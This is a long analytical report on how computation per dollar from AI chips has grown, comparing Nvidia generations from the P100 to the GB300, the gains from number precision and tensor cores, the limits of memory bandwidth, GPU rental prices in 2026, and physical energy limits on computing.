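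Computation per dollar levelled off again in late 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that it rose only 2 to 3% between the third and fourth quarters. A flat stretch of a year or more is normal in this series and is not evidence of a limit. Detecting a slowdown would require comparing whole generations of chips.

The estimate also depends on how the trend is fitted. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling time of about 2.05 years. The fitted line is steeper because the early average barely moved for over a year. Epoch AI's interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years covers both results, but it reflects only the scatter of the 12 quarters around the line, not the chance that these years, with one big change of generation, were unusual. The comparison of the P100 with the GB300 covers nine years and several generations. Its doubling time of 1.7 to 2.0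 years makes it unlikely that the growth of 2023 to 2025 was due to chance.

### The case for a slowdown

The evidence of a slowdown is strongest for ordinary processors. In the late 1990s the performance of Intel's desktop processors grew by around 70% a year, a rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues compare with that of Nvidia's fastest chips. Flamm found that Intel's list prices fell by 3% a year in the early 2010s. At that rate, performance per dollar would take more than 20 years to double. Large customers may have paid less than the list price, but the true rate of improvement would have to be far higher to match the 1990s.

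The rates from AI Impacts also suggest a slowdown. Computation per dollar grows 316-fold in a decade at the longer-term rate of tenfold every four years, but only 4- to 10-fold at the more recent rate. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, similarly estimated in a 2020 draft report that Epoch AI quotes that the doubling time was one to two years until the mid-2000s and three to four years between about 2008 and 2018.

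Graphics chips also seem to have improved more slowly at a fixed precision. For 32-bit numbers, both Epoch AI's 2022 study and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that computation per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, compared with 1.6 years in Nordhaus's series. Bergal's older estimate of 4.4 years is slower still, but it probably rests on very few chips, since Epoch AI counted only nine data points behind Bergal's fastest rate and considered that too few to trust.

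Computation per dollar has grown slowest in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. Among Nvidia's datacentre chips with few 64-bit units, it grew by 4.9% a year. The fastest chips have even become slower at 64-bit arithmetic. The H100 could do 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second in 2022, but the B300, released three years later, can do at most 2 trillion.

Nvidia caused that drop, not physics, by choosing to use the space on its chip for the shorter numbers that AI companies want. In 2025 AMD's best datacentre chip was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 on 64-bit numbers. Scientists who can only use Nvidia's chips had to pay more for 64-bit computation, but another company could still provide it cheaply.

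The timing is a more general problem with attributing the slowdown to quantum limits. Almost all the evidence for the slowdown comes from before 2018, and by Cotra's account it started in the mid-2000s. Transistor gates were still too long then for much tunnelling from source to drain. The failure of Dennard scaling around 2005 fits that date much better. Transistor costs stopped falling after 2012, which probably prolonged the slowdown.

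None of the series in the table covers ordinary processors from 2020 to 2025. Growth in their computation per dollar may have slowed further in those years as transistor density grew more slowly, or recovered as AMD gave Intel more competition.

### The case against a slowdown

Estimates that cover most or all of the period in which growth was expected to slow show computation per dollar for AI chips doubling every 1.7 to 2.0 years. Whether this matches the earlier pace depends on which historical estimate is used, and those differ almost as much as the recent ones.

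In Nordhaus's series, computation per dollar doubled every 1.6 years, so AI chips have improved at the same rate or slightly more slowly. A longer series for ordinary processors, from 1940 to 2019, measures FLOP/s instead of instructions. Epoch AI lists it as a tenfold rise every 7.7 years, or a doubling every 2.3 years, and AI chips have improved slightly faster than that. The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation used both kinds of measure and found a similar gap between them. Even AI chips have improved more slowly than computers did in the fastest decades, for which Kurzweil and AI Impacts put the doubling time at 1.0 to 1.2 years.

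The long-run average is a fairer baseline than the 1980s and 1990s, because the forecasters expected growth to fall below its usual rate. Growth in those two decades was unusually fast because smaller transistors also ran faster without using more power per unit of area. But someone in 2000 who extrapolated the 1990s trend would have expected far more computation per dollar by 2025 than anyone got.

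AI chips took over a large class of work from ordinary processors, much as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Dismissing them as a special case only because they improved would be circular. But counting them changes the hardware partway through the comparison. A program that ran on an ordinary processor in 2005 can benefit from the new chips only if a programmer can rewrite it as thousands of identical calculations that run at once, so some of the growth depends on rewriting programs.

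Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth will continue at the same pace, because many of the gains came from measures, such as using shorter numbers, that designers cannot repeat indefinitely. This prediction concerns the years after 2025 and does not change the record up to then.

### Which rate applies to which work

Training and running AI models mostly means multiplying large blocks of low-precision numbers, so the doubling times of 1.7 to 2.0 years apply best to that work. For physical simulations that need 32-bit numbers and run well on graphics chips, the doubling time has been closer to 2.5 years. Software that runs one step at a time on an ordinary processor has had the slowest growth in computation per dollar of the three since the mid-2000s.

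All of these rates apply only if the chip can fetch its data fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that moves between a chip and its memory each second. Among Nvidia's datacentre chips, memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling every 9.2 years (Del Sozzo and colleagues). Memory capacity per dollar doubled about every 8 years. This doesn't hold back a program that does a great deal of arithmetic on each number it fetches, but a program that uses each number only once will speed up only as fast as memory bandwidth grows.

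Over ten years, a doubling every 2.0 years gives 32 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, while a doubling every 9.2 years gives 2.1 times as much memory bandwidth. A buyer in 2025 whose work depended on bandwidth could reasonably have said that progress had nearly stopped, while a buyer of the same chip whose work depended on 16-bit arithmetic would have seen no slowdown.

The 1.7-year doubling time doesn't apply to every kind of simulation, so anyone forecasting the cost of a brain simulation has to know what number format it would use and how much data it would move.

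### What happened to prices in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting one H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips became available. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a dollar of rent bought about 2.1 quintillion (2.1 × 10¹⁸) operations in October and 1.5 quintillion in March, or 28% fewer.

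SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 companies that rent chips or rent them out, and checks their answers against actual deals. It also arranges some deals and sells market data, so it knows the market well but has a financial interest in it. According to its report, companies that had rented H100s two or three years earlier were renewing at their original price, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026.

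The shortage arose partly because demand grew quickly as people began to use AI agents for programming and other long tasks. Memory also became scarce, and contract prices for some types rose to four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some operators postponed or dropped new datacentres, which reduced supply further.

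Prices stayed high into the autumn, though the sources disagree on how high. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rent for an H100 on the trading platform Ornn had risen by 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour on 7 September. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 in transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. IntuitionLabs found that list prices also rose, by 15% between August and October for H100s booked in advance from Amazon and by 21% at Runpod, a smaller provider.

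Because advertised prices are 29% above actual ones, joining figures from different sources into one trend is risky. Even a single index can mislead if the chips it covers change. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median advertised price of the newest group of chips rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Blackwell chips were only just going on sale in late 2024, so much of the rise must come from more powerful and expensive models joining the group. The group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

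At September prices on Ornn, a dollar of rent bought only about 10% more computation on a B200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, than on an H100. The B200 cost $6.75 an hour, 2.06 times as much as the H100, and its peak 16-bit speed is about 2.3 times as high. By purchase price, Epoch AI puts the computation-per-dollar advantage of the similar GB200 at 76%. When every chip has a customer, owners of old chips can charge nearly as much per operation as owners of new ones.

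Renters paid for memory as well as operations. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it rented for 39% more. This fits the slow growth in memory per dollar.

Purchase prices moved less. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, close to the $26,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2023 to 2025. Spheron rents out chips, and asking prices for single cards may be higher than large buyers pay. Still, a chip that came out in 2022 would normally have become much cheaper by 2026. A year's rent at $2.35 an hour comes to about $20,600, most of the price of a card, though the owner also pays for the server, the building and the electricity.

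The price of AI services is a poor guide to how much computation a dollar buys. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents and the prices of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge, moved in opposite directions during 2026. The price of a token also depends on the software, the size of the model and the seller's profit margin.

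Computation per dollar fell for people who had to rent chips in 2026, because the H100 became more expensive while its design stayed the same. A limit on the size of transistors can't explain this, since it can't raise the price of a chip that already exists. The forecasters had expected a different kind of slowdown, in which engineers ran out of ways to make better chips.

The cost of shrinking transistors may have indirectly made the shortage longer. SemiAnalysis lists TSMC's 3 nm production among the bottlenecks, and very few companies can afford factories for such nodes, so supply responds slowly when demand jumps. This cost would not explain the shortage of memory chips or the sudden rise in demand.

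The effect is also small compared with the long-term trend. If computation per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the rise in rents from October 2025 to March 2026 cancelled about ten months of progress. Part of that rise may already be reversing. Late in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. If rents return to their old path as supply catches up, the shortage will have delayed cheaper computation by less than a year. A lasting slowdown will look more likely if rents stay high even when chips are plentiful, or if the generation after Blackwell costs as much per operation to buy.

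## How did chips give more computation per dollar without cheaper transistors?

Computation per dollar kept growing mainly because each transistor did much more arithmetic. A dollar spent on an Nvidia AI chip in 2025 bought about 37 times as much computation as in 2016, but only about 2.5 times as many transistors. Most of the difference came from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The rest came from using shorter numbers and faster clocks. Designers can make most of these changes only once.

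### Nvidia's P100 and GB300 compared

Adding transistor counts to Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 with the GB300 shows where the gain came from. The counts are from NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) and a later NVIDIA article on the GB300. The prices below follow from Epoch AI's figures. For example, the GB300 is 3.8 times as fast as a $26,000 H100 and gives 2.33 times as much computation per dollar, so it must cost about $42,000.

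| | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second × bits per number | 299 trillion | 60,000 trillion | 200 |
| Price in 2025 dollars | about $7,700 | about $42,000 | 5.5 |
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 208 billion | 13.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.73 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 10.9 |
| Maximum power | 250 watts | 1,400 watts | 5.6 |

Transistors per dollar rose by a factor of 13.6 ÷ 5.5 = 2.5, and performance per transistor rose by a factor of 200 ÷ 13.6 = 15. Multiplied together, these give the 37-fold gain in computation per dollar. If performance per transistor had stayed the same, computation per dollar would have doubled only every seven years.

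The factor of 2.5 is a poor measure of what transistors cost to make, because the price also covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit. Bajarin estimates that a large 5 nm chip costs $5.40 per billion transistors. At that rate, the GB300's transistors cost about $1,100, less than 3% of its price. Nvidia could therefore sell more transistors per dollar while the cost of making each one stayed flat.

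The gain in transistors per dollar depends somewhat on what is counted. The Register's *Inside Nvidia's Pascal-powered Tesla P100* (2016) gives the P100 150 billion transistors, including its memory. Counting the GB300's memory in the same way would raise the gain to about 3.2. The article also lists a server with eight P100s at $129,000, or about $16,100 per chip. That is more than twice the price of the chip alone, so comparing whole servers could give a different result.

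The 15-fold gain in performance per transistor has three parts. The P100 ran at up to 1.3 GHz, and the H100 of 2022 at up to about 2 GHz. If the GB300 runs as fast as the H100, its clock accounts for a factor of 1.5. Extra circuits for 4-bit numbers account for another 1.5. The remaining factor of 6.5 comes from needing fewer transistors for each operation, as this estimate shows:

| Chip | Year | Transistors per 16-bit operation in each clock cycle |
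| --- | --- | --- |
| P100 | 2016 | 1,070,000 |
| V100 | 2017 | 270,000 |
| A100 | 2020 | 240,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 160,000 |
| GB300 | 2025 | about 165,000 |

More than half of the improvement, a factor of four, came in a single year. From 2017 to 2025 the number fell by a factor of only about 1.6, and it did not fall after the H100.

### Circuits that multiply whole matrices

The large drop in 2017 came from tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced with the V100. AI programs spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The P100 computed each matrix product with many small instructions. On the V100, one instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, for a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

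Doing more arithmetic per instruction reduces the share of energy spent on overhead. The chip has to fetch and decode every instruction and collect its inputs. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a talk at the National University of Singapore, Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally said these steps use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on older 45 nm technology. A single multiplication and addition uses 1.5 picojoules, so overhead takes 95% of the instruction's energy. The 4 × 4 instruction uses 110 picojoules for its arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to 21%.

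A matrix instruction also uses each input several times. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, which would need 128 input numbers if done separately. The two matrices contain only 32 numbers, because each number is used in four multiplications.

Future chips can gain little more this way. Dally put the overhead on Nvidia's current chips at about 11%, so removing all of it would let them do about 12% more arithmetic with the same energy.

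Nvidia's competitors have made the same gain. In 2017, Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's on 16-bit numbers, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. AMD added its own matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's.

Nvidia also made room for AI arithmetic by cutting back its 64-bit hardware. The P100 could do 4.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second (NVIDIA, 2016), more than twice as many as the B300, although the B300 has 13.6 times as many transistors. Little 64-bit hardware is left, so cutting it further would free little more space.

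Designing chips only for AI may have left limited room for further energy savings. In an experimental AI-only chip that Nvidia built, arithmetic already took 47% of the energy (NVIDIA). Even if everything else had used no energy, the chip would have done only 2.1 times as much work for the same energy.

A more specialised chip is also more likely to become obsolete. Dally gave the example of DeepSeek V3, an AI model that handled attention (the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another) differently from earlier models. A chip with the older method built into its circuits would have run DeepSeek V3 badly. Nvidia therefore tries to build in only operations that almost every model needs, such as matrix multiplication.

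### How short can the numbers get?

A chip multiplies two numbers in much the same way as long multiplication. The circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds the results, so doubling the length of the numbers makes the circuit roughly four times as large. NVIDIA's figures for 45 nm technology are close to this rule. A multiplier for 32-bit whole numbers takes up 3,495 square micrometres and one for 8-bit numbers takes up 282, so the larger is about 12 times the size of the smaller, compared with 16 times under the rule. For floating-point numbers, going from 16 to 32 bits makes the multiplier 4.7 times as large. Adders for whole numbers grow only in proportion to the length of the numbers.

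Halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles a chip's speed, though, because the chip also has to move and store every bit, and halving the length only halves the number of bits. The GB300 is an exception, with a 4-bit speed three times its 8-bit speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia increased the 4-bit speed by sacrificing performance in other number formats.

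Epoch AI multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits, so its 200-fold gain leaves out most of the benefit of shorter numbers. The GB300 does about 800 times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as the P100 does on 16-bit ones, which is 146 times as many per dollar. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the GB300 does about 24 times as many per dollar, by Nvidia's figures. The earlier comparison gave 21 times because it used the B300, which is slightly slower.

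*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an earlier study by Hobbhahn and colleagues in which features such as support for shorter numbers also raised computation per dollar, by up to ten times.

Dally considers shorter numbers the largest source of progress in Nvidia's chips. He counted a 5,000-fold gain in speed over about 12 years and attributed a factor of 32 to going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers. Better manufacturing contributed a factor of 3, skipping zeros a factor of 2, and using two pieces of silicon rather than one a further factor of 2. That leaves a factor of about 13 for more complex instructions.

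Speed gains of this kind are known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive. The name came from IEEE Spectrum, according to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such figures count operations on short and long numbers as equal, which makes progress look almost twice as fast as in their own results. They also consider it implausible that chips can keep moving to shorter numbers.

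A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Nvidia gives every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so that the available values cover the range those numbers need. This adds half a bit per number. Clipping unusually large values leaves more of the available values for the common ones, and Dally said this made 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. According to Nvidia, models that use the format are often within about 1% of their accuracy with 8-bit numbers. The company recommends it for running AI models, but many other programs need more precise numbers.

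The length of the numbers can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. If each halving doubled the speed, chips would do four times as many operations, but Epoch AI's measure would not rise. If each halving tripled the speed, as the last one did on the GB300, chips would do nine times as many operations and the measure would rise by a factor of 2.25. The scale factor also adds proportionally more as numbers shrink, since the half bit it adds to each number is a quarter of a 2-bit number.

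Dally expects chips to use "quite a bit less than four bits" per number. He mentioned coding methods that average less than one bit per number, but these mainly save memory, since a chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying them. He conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that going below 4 bits would be harder than going from 32 to 16.

### Larger chips, more power and stacked memory

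Nvidia also made its chips larger. The P100 had an area of 610 square millimetres. The V100, A100 and H100 have areas of 814 to 826, close to the most that TSMC, which manufactures them, can print at once. The GB300's generation joins two pieces of about that size, called dies, for a total of more than 1,600 square millimetres, according to Tirumala and Wong (2024). Of the 13.6-fold rise in transistors, a factor of about 2.6 came from the larger area and 5.2 from higher density.

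Nvidia can keep adding dies to a chip, but each one adds to the cost, so larger area increases speed per chip much more than computation per dollar. The main benefit of putting two dies in one chip is faster communication, at 10 terabytes per second between the dies compared with 1.8 between separate chips. Nvidia will count each die as a GPU starting with its next generation, Rubin, according to SemiAnalysis' *Jensen math changes every year*, so comparisons per GPU will need adjusting.

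Running a chip at higher power gets more computation from the same silicon. Nvidia sold the P100 in 250-watt and 300-watt versions, and the 300-watt version was 14% faster because it ran at a higher clock speed. Maximum power per square millimetre roughly doubled from the P100 to the H100, from 0.41 to 0.86 watts, and is about the same in the GB300 as in the H100. Raising it further would require better cooling. A comparison of purchase prices also leaves out the cost of the extra electricity.

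The P100 was also Nvidia's first chip to use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires. This let Nvidia widen the path between memory and processor from 384 bits to 4,096 in one generation. Over the next nine years, the width only doubled, to 8,192 bits, and most of the growth in bandwidth came from sending data faster along each connection.

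Stacked memory did not make bandwidth much cheaper. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' study, memory bandwidth per dollar followed almost the same trend for chips with stacked memory as for those with ordinary graphics memory, mainly because the stacked-memory chips cost more.

### Memory falls behind arithmetic

The GB300 has 10.9 times the P100's memory bandwidth for 5.5 times the price, so bandwidth per dollar only doubled in nine years. This slow growth is a serious limit on running language models.

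A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. With a single user, the chip multiplies each weight only once before reading the next.

The P100 can read about 366 billion 16-bit numbers per second and do 18.7 trillion operations per second. To reach that peak speed, a program has to use each number in about 26 multiplications, each followed by an addition. The GB300 can read about 16 trillion 4-bit numbers per second and do 15,000 trillion operations per second, so a program has to use each number about 470 times. A program that uses each number only once therefore runs at about 4% of peak speed on the P100 and 0.2% on the GB300.

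Companies get around this by serving many users together, so the chip reads the weights once for everyone. But each user's text needs its own stored data, which the chip still has to read separately. Large groups also make each user wait longer.

Shorter numbers have partly made up for the slow growth in memory bandwidth. Because a 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, the GB300 reads 44 times as many numbers per second as the P100, or 8 times as many per dollar. These gains will end when numbers cannot get any shorter. The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth is already growing. The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the GB200, which came out only a few months earlier, but has the same memory bandwidth.

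### The argument from the A100 and H100

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) looked at Nvidia's then-latest chips and concluded that progress had fallen well behind Moore's law. They were estimating the chance that within 20 years AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They thought this would require computing costs, or the amount of computation needed, to fall by a factor of at least 100,000, and they expected hardware to provide only a small part of that reduction.

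Their main evidence was a comparison of Nvidia servers with eight chips each. From the A100 server of 2020 to the H100 server, which they dated to 2023, computation per dollar rose 2.1 times, or about 27% a year. Transistor density rose by only 50%, and transistors per dollar did not rise.

They divided the H100's 3.2-fold gain in speed into factors of about 1.5 from density, 1.4 from a faster clock and 1.5 from more operations per transistor in each cycle. They argued that density would grow more slowly, since TSMC itself was forecasting smaller gains. They were even more confident that clock speeds would not keep rising, because power and leakage had held them to a few gigahertz for nearly two decades. Design had the most room for improvement, though Nvidia had perhaps already used the best ideas. They expected computation per dollar to rise by a factor of 10 to 100 in 15 years. Growth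 of 27% a year would give a factor of about 38.

Without counting the A100's ability to skip zeros, computation per dollar rose about 2.0-fold from the V100 to the A100, almost the same as in the next generation, the H100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought progress was slowing from one generation to the next, because their table showed a 4.1-fold gain from the V100 to the A100. The table uses peak speeds for the A100 and H100 that are doubled by skipping zeros, which the V100 could not do. SemiAnalysis writes that "no one uses" the feature and gives the H100's real speed as half the advertised one.

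The table below leaves out zero-skipping and adds later chips. The first two rows use server prices from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and the others use Epoch AI's chip prices, starting with the H100's price in early 2023.

| Change | Transistors per dollar | Performance per transistor | Computation per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 to A100 | × 2.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.0 |
| A100 to H100 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 | × 2.1 |
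| H100 to GB200 | × 2.2 | × 1.0 | × 2.1 |
| H100 to GB300, 8-bit | × 2.0 | × 1.0 | × 1.9 |
| H100 to GB300, 4-bit | × 2.0 | × 1.5 | × 2.9 |

The source of the gain changed with each generation, so the step from the A100 to the H100 was a poor basis for predicting either factor. After the H100, the gain came from more transistors per dollar. A sharp fall in manufacturing cost is unlikely to explain this, because the H100 and GB200 use versions of the same TSMC process. More likely, Nvidia charged a high price per transistor for the H100 and a lower one for the GB200.

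So far, the forecast of 27% a year has been too low. At that rate, the gain from early 2023 to the GB200 at the end of 2024 would have been a factor of 1.5, but it was 2.1, or about 55% a year. For the GB300 in mid-2025, the predicted factor was 1.7, and the actual factor was 1.9 at 8 bits and 2.9 at 4 bits. Counting from the H100's release in 2022 lowers the GB200's rate to about 40% a year, which is still above the 36% needed for a hundredfold gain in 15 years. But two chips are too few to judge a 15-year forecast, and at 8 bits the GB300 is close to the prediction.

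The forecast's technical reasoning has held up better. Transistor density rose 2.5 times from the V100 to the A100, 1.5 times from the A100 to the H100, and at most 1.3 times from the H100 to the GB200. Performance per transistor, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw the most room for improvement, has not improved since the H100 except on 4-bit numbers. Computation per dollar exceeded their forecast because of prices and the use of numbers with fewer bits, and neither can keep producing such gains indefinitely.

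### Custom chips and Nvidia's margin

Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 suggest that better design can still make computation far cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the GB200 provides 1.76 times as much computation per dollar as the H100 at its 2025 price, the GB300 2.33 times, the Trainium2 4.38 times and the TPU v6e 5.88 times.

But these figures compare customers' prices for Nvidia's chips with what Google and Amazon pay to have theirs made. That cost includes the manufacturing partners' profit, but not the markup Google or Amazon would add when renting the chips out. It also covers only production, not design, which is expensive. Dally estimated that a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years of work.

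Nvidia's margin on the GB300 would have to be 60% to explain the whole gap with the TPU v6e. Production would then make up 40% of the price, and a GB300 sold at cost would give as much computation per dollar as a TPU v6e, since 2.33 ÷ 0.40 is about 5.8. Without the GB300's extra 4-bit speed, the margin would have to be about 74%. It would have to be 70% for the GB200 and 83% for the older H100.

Margins of this size are plausible. By the estimate above, the GB300's transistors cost about $1,100 to make. Even if its memory, packaging and testing cost ten times as much as that, the chip would cost about $12,000 to produce, leaving Nvidia a margin of 71%.

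An earlier generation also suggests that the designs differ little. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described Google's TPU v4, which was designed for AI from the start, as essentially half of an Nvidia A100, with about the same performance per transistor and per watt. Google may have got more performance from each transistor in the v6e, but most of that chip's advantage in Epoch AI's figures probably comes from the missing profit margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies, and those prices will allow a fairer comparison.

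A lower profit margin could also make computation cheaper without a better chip. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve and computation per dollar would double, though this could happen only once. In the short term, prices may rise instead. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, argues that Nvidia sets prices according to what a chip is worth to its buyers, and estimates that Rubin chips might cost nearly five times as much per watt as Blackwell chips. At that price, Rubin would have to do nearly five times as much computation per watt to match Blackwell's computation per dollar.

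## How far do energy and heat let computation per dollar rise?

Published estimates of the energy limit allow computation per dollar to rise another 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold. That would take 17 to 28 years if it doubles every 1.7 years, or 30 to 50 years if it doubles every three. More pessimistic assumptions about voltage and wiring allow only about a 200-fold rise. Electricity is still a small part of an AI chip's lifetime cost, so the energy limit has had little effect on prices so far. Heat, however, has kept clock speeds nearly flat since about 2005.

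### Dennard scaling and its failure

A transistor uses energy whenever it switches, because the circuit has to charge and discharge its gate and the wires attached to it. The power this takes is roughly proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the gate and wires hold per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the number of switches per second.

Under Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, a transistor's dimensions and supply voltage shrink in the same proportion. If a new node reduces both to 0.7 times their old values, capacitance also falls to 0.7 times, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as often. Its power, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, becomes 0.7 × 0.7² ÷ 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre,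 even though it has twice as many transistors and they run 43% faster.

If the voltage stays the same, the power per transistor does not fall (0.7 × 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1), and heat per square millimetre doubles with every node. Even at a fixed clock speed, heat per square millimetre rises by 43% per node.

Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on at a gate voltage called its threshold. When the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor will carry too little current. But a lower threshold also lowers the barrier that blocks current when the transistor is off, and thermal leakage rises about tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops. Cutting a threshold of 0.3 volts by 30% therefore raises leakage about 32-fold, however well made the transistor is.

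In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu show that an H100 with the leakage of older flat transistors would lose about 520 of its maximum 700 watts before doing any work. (CMOS is the standard type of silicon logic circuit.) With the leakage that engineers have measured in fin-shaped transistors, it would lose about a hundredth of a watt. Fins solved most of the leakage problem but did not let the voltage fall much further. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and one estimate that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to hold back leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would only halve the energy per switch.

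According to Fisk's article for the Simons Foundation, processor clock speeds doubled roughly every two years until 2005. They then levelled off because faster chips would have needed better cooling than air. Designers used the extra transistors to do more in each clock cycle and to put several processors on one chip. Fisk expected the next generations to need water cooling. Water carries away 4,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, but it makes a system more expensive and harder to maintain.

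### Operations per joule and the electricity bill

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of operations a computer does per joule doubles at a regular interval. Ho and colleagues give the interval as 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. Graphics chips working on 32-bit numbers have also doubled their efficiency about every 2.7 years.

The Nvidia chips compared earlier allow a more recent estimate. The table assumes that each chip runs at full power for five years on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, as in Ho and colleagues' calculation for the H100.

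| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | Price | Electricity over five years | Electricity's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P100 (2016) | 0.075 trillion | $7,700 | $1,100 | 12% |
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 trillion | $30,000 | $3,100 | 9% |
| GB300 (2025) | 1.8 trillion | $42,000 | $6,100 | 13% |

Over the nine years, 16-bit operations per joule doubled about every two years, faster than Koomey's law. But from the H100 to the GB300 they rose by only about a quarter, a pace at which doubling takes nine years. The GB300 is much more efficient on 4-bit numbers, at about 10.7 trillion operations per joule, so most of the recent progress has come from using shorter numbers.

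Electricity's share of the cost has barely changed since 2016, because operations per joule and operations per dollar rose by almost the same factor. The table leaves out cooling, which would raise the share, and the rest of the server, which would lower it.

Running one watt for five years costs $4.38 at this price, so electricity costs more than the chip only if the chip sells for less than $4.38 per watt of power. The GB300 sells for about $30 per watt. For a chip with the GB300's speed and price, electricity would cost more than the chip if it did fewer than about 260 billion 16-bit operations per joule. The GB300 does seven times as many.

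That threshold rises as chips get cheaper. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years and operations per joule double every 2.7 years, electricity will become the main cost in about 2038. This would happen sooner if Nvidia's profit margin shrank. If a GB300 costs $12,000 to produce, a buyer who paid only that much would already spend a third of the total cost on electricity.

### From the Landauer limit to a real chip

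Even free hardware would need electricity, so the number of operations a dollar can buy is limited by the number a joule can power. The calculation starts from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, and thermodynamics requires the number of possible states of the surroundings to at least double in return, which takes heat. *The Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2002) gives the heat needed for each doubling as 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin of temperature. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the same as *kT* ln 2.

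Experiments have come close to this figure. *Quantum Landauer Erasure using magnetic tunneling junctions* (2026) reports, from simulations and measurements of a magnetic memory device, that slowly resetting a bit takes (4.1 ± 2.0) × 10⁻²¹ joules.

If each operation erased one bit using the least possible energy, a joule would power 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 million times as many as on an H100. Real circuits cannot come close to that, for three reasons.

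Transistors need a margin against errors. A chip's 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, switch 10²⁰ times a second in total. If heat causes an error with probability exp(−*E*/*kT*) per switch, limiting errors to one a second takes an energy barrier *E* of 46 *kT*, and limiting them to one a year takes about 63 *kT*, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is about 90 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, which covers earlier estimates.

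An operation also requires many transistors to switch. Ho and colleagues count 368 transistors in a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, and round this down to 300 because designers can usually save a few. About a tenth of the transistors switch at any time, which gives 30 switches per operation. Control circuits and other overhead could raise this to 3,000.

Finally, the circuit has to charge its wires. The energy per operation is

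capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × *V*²

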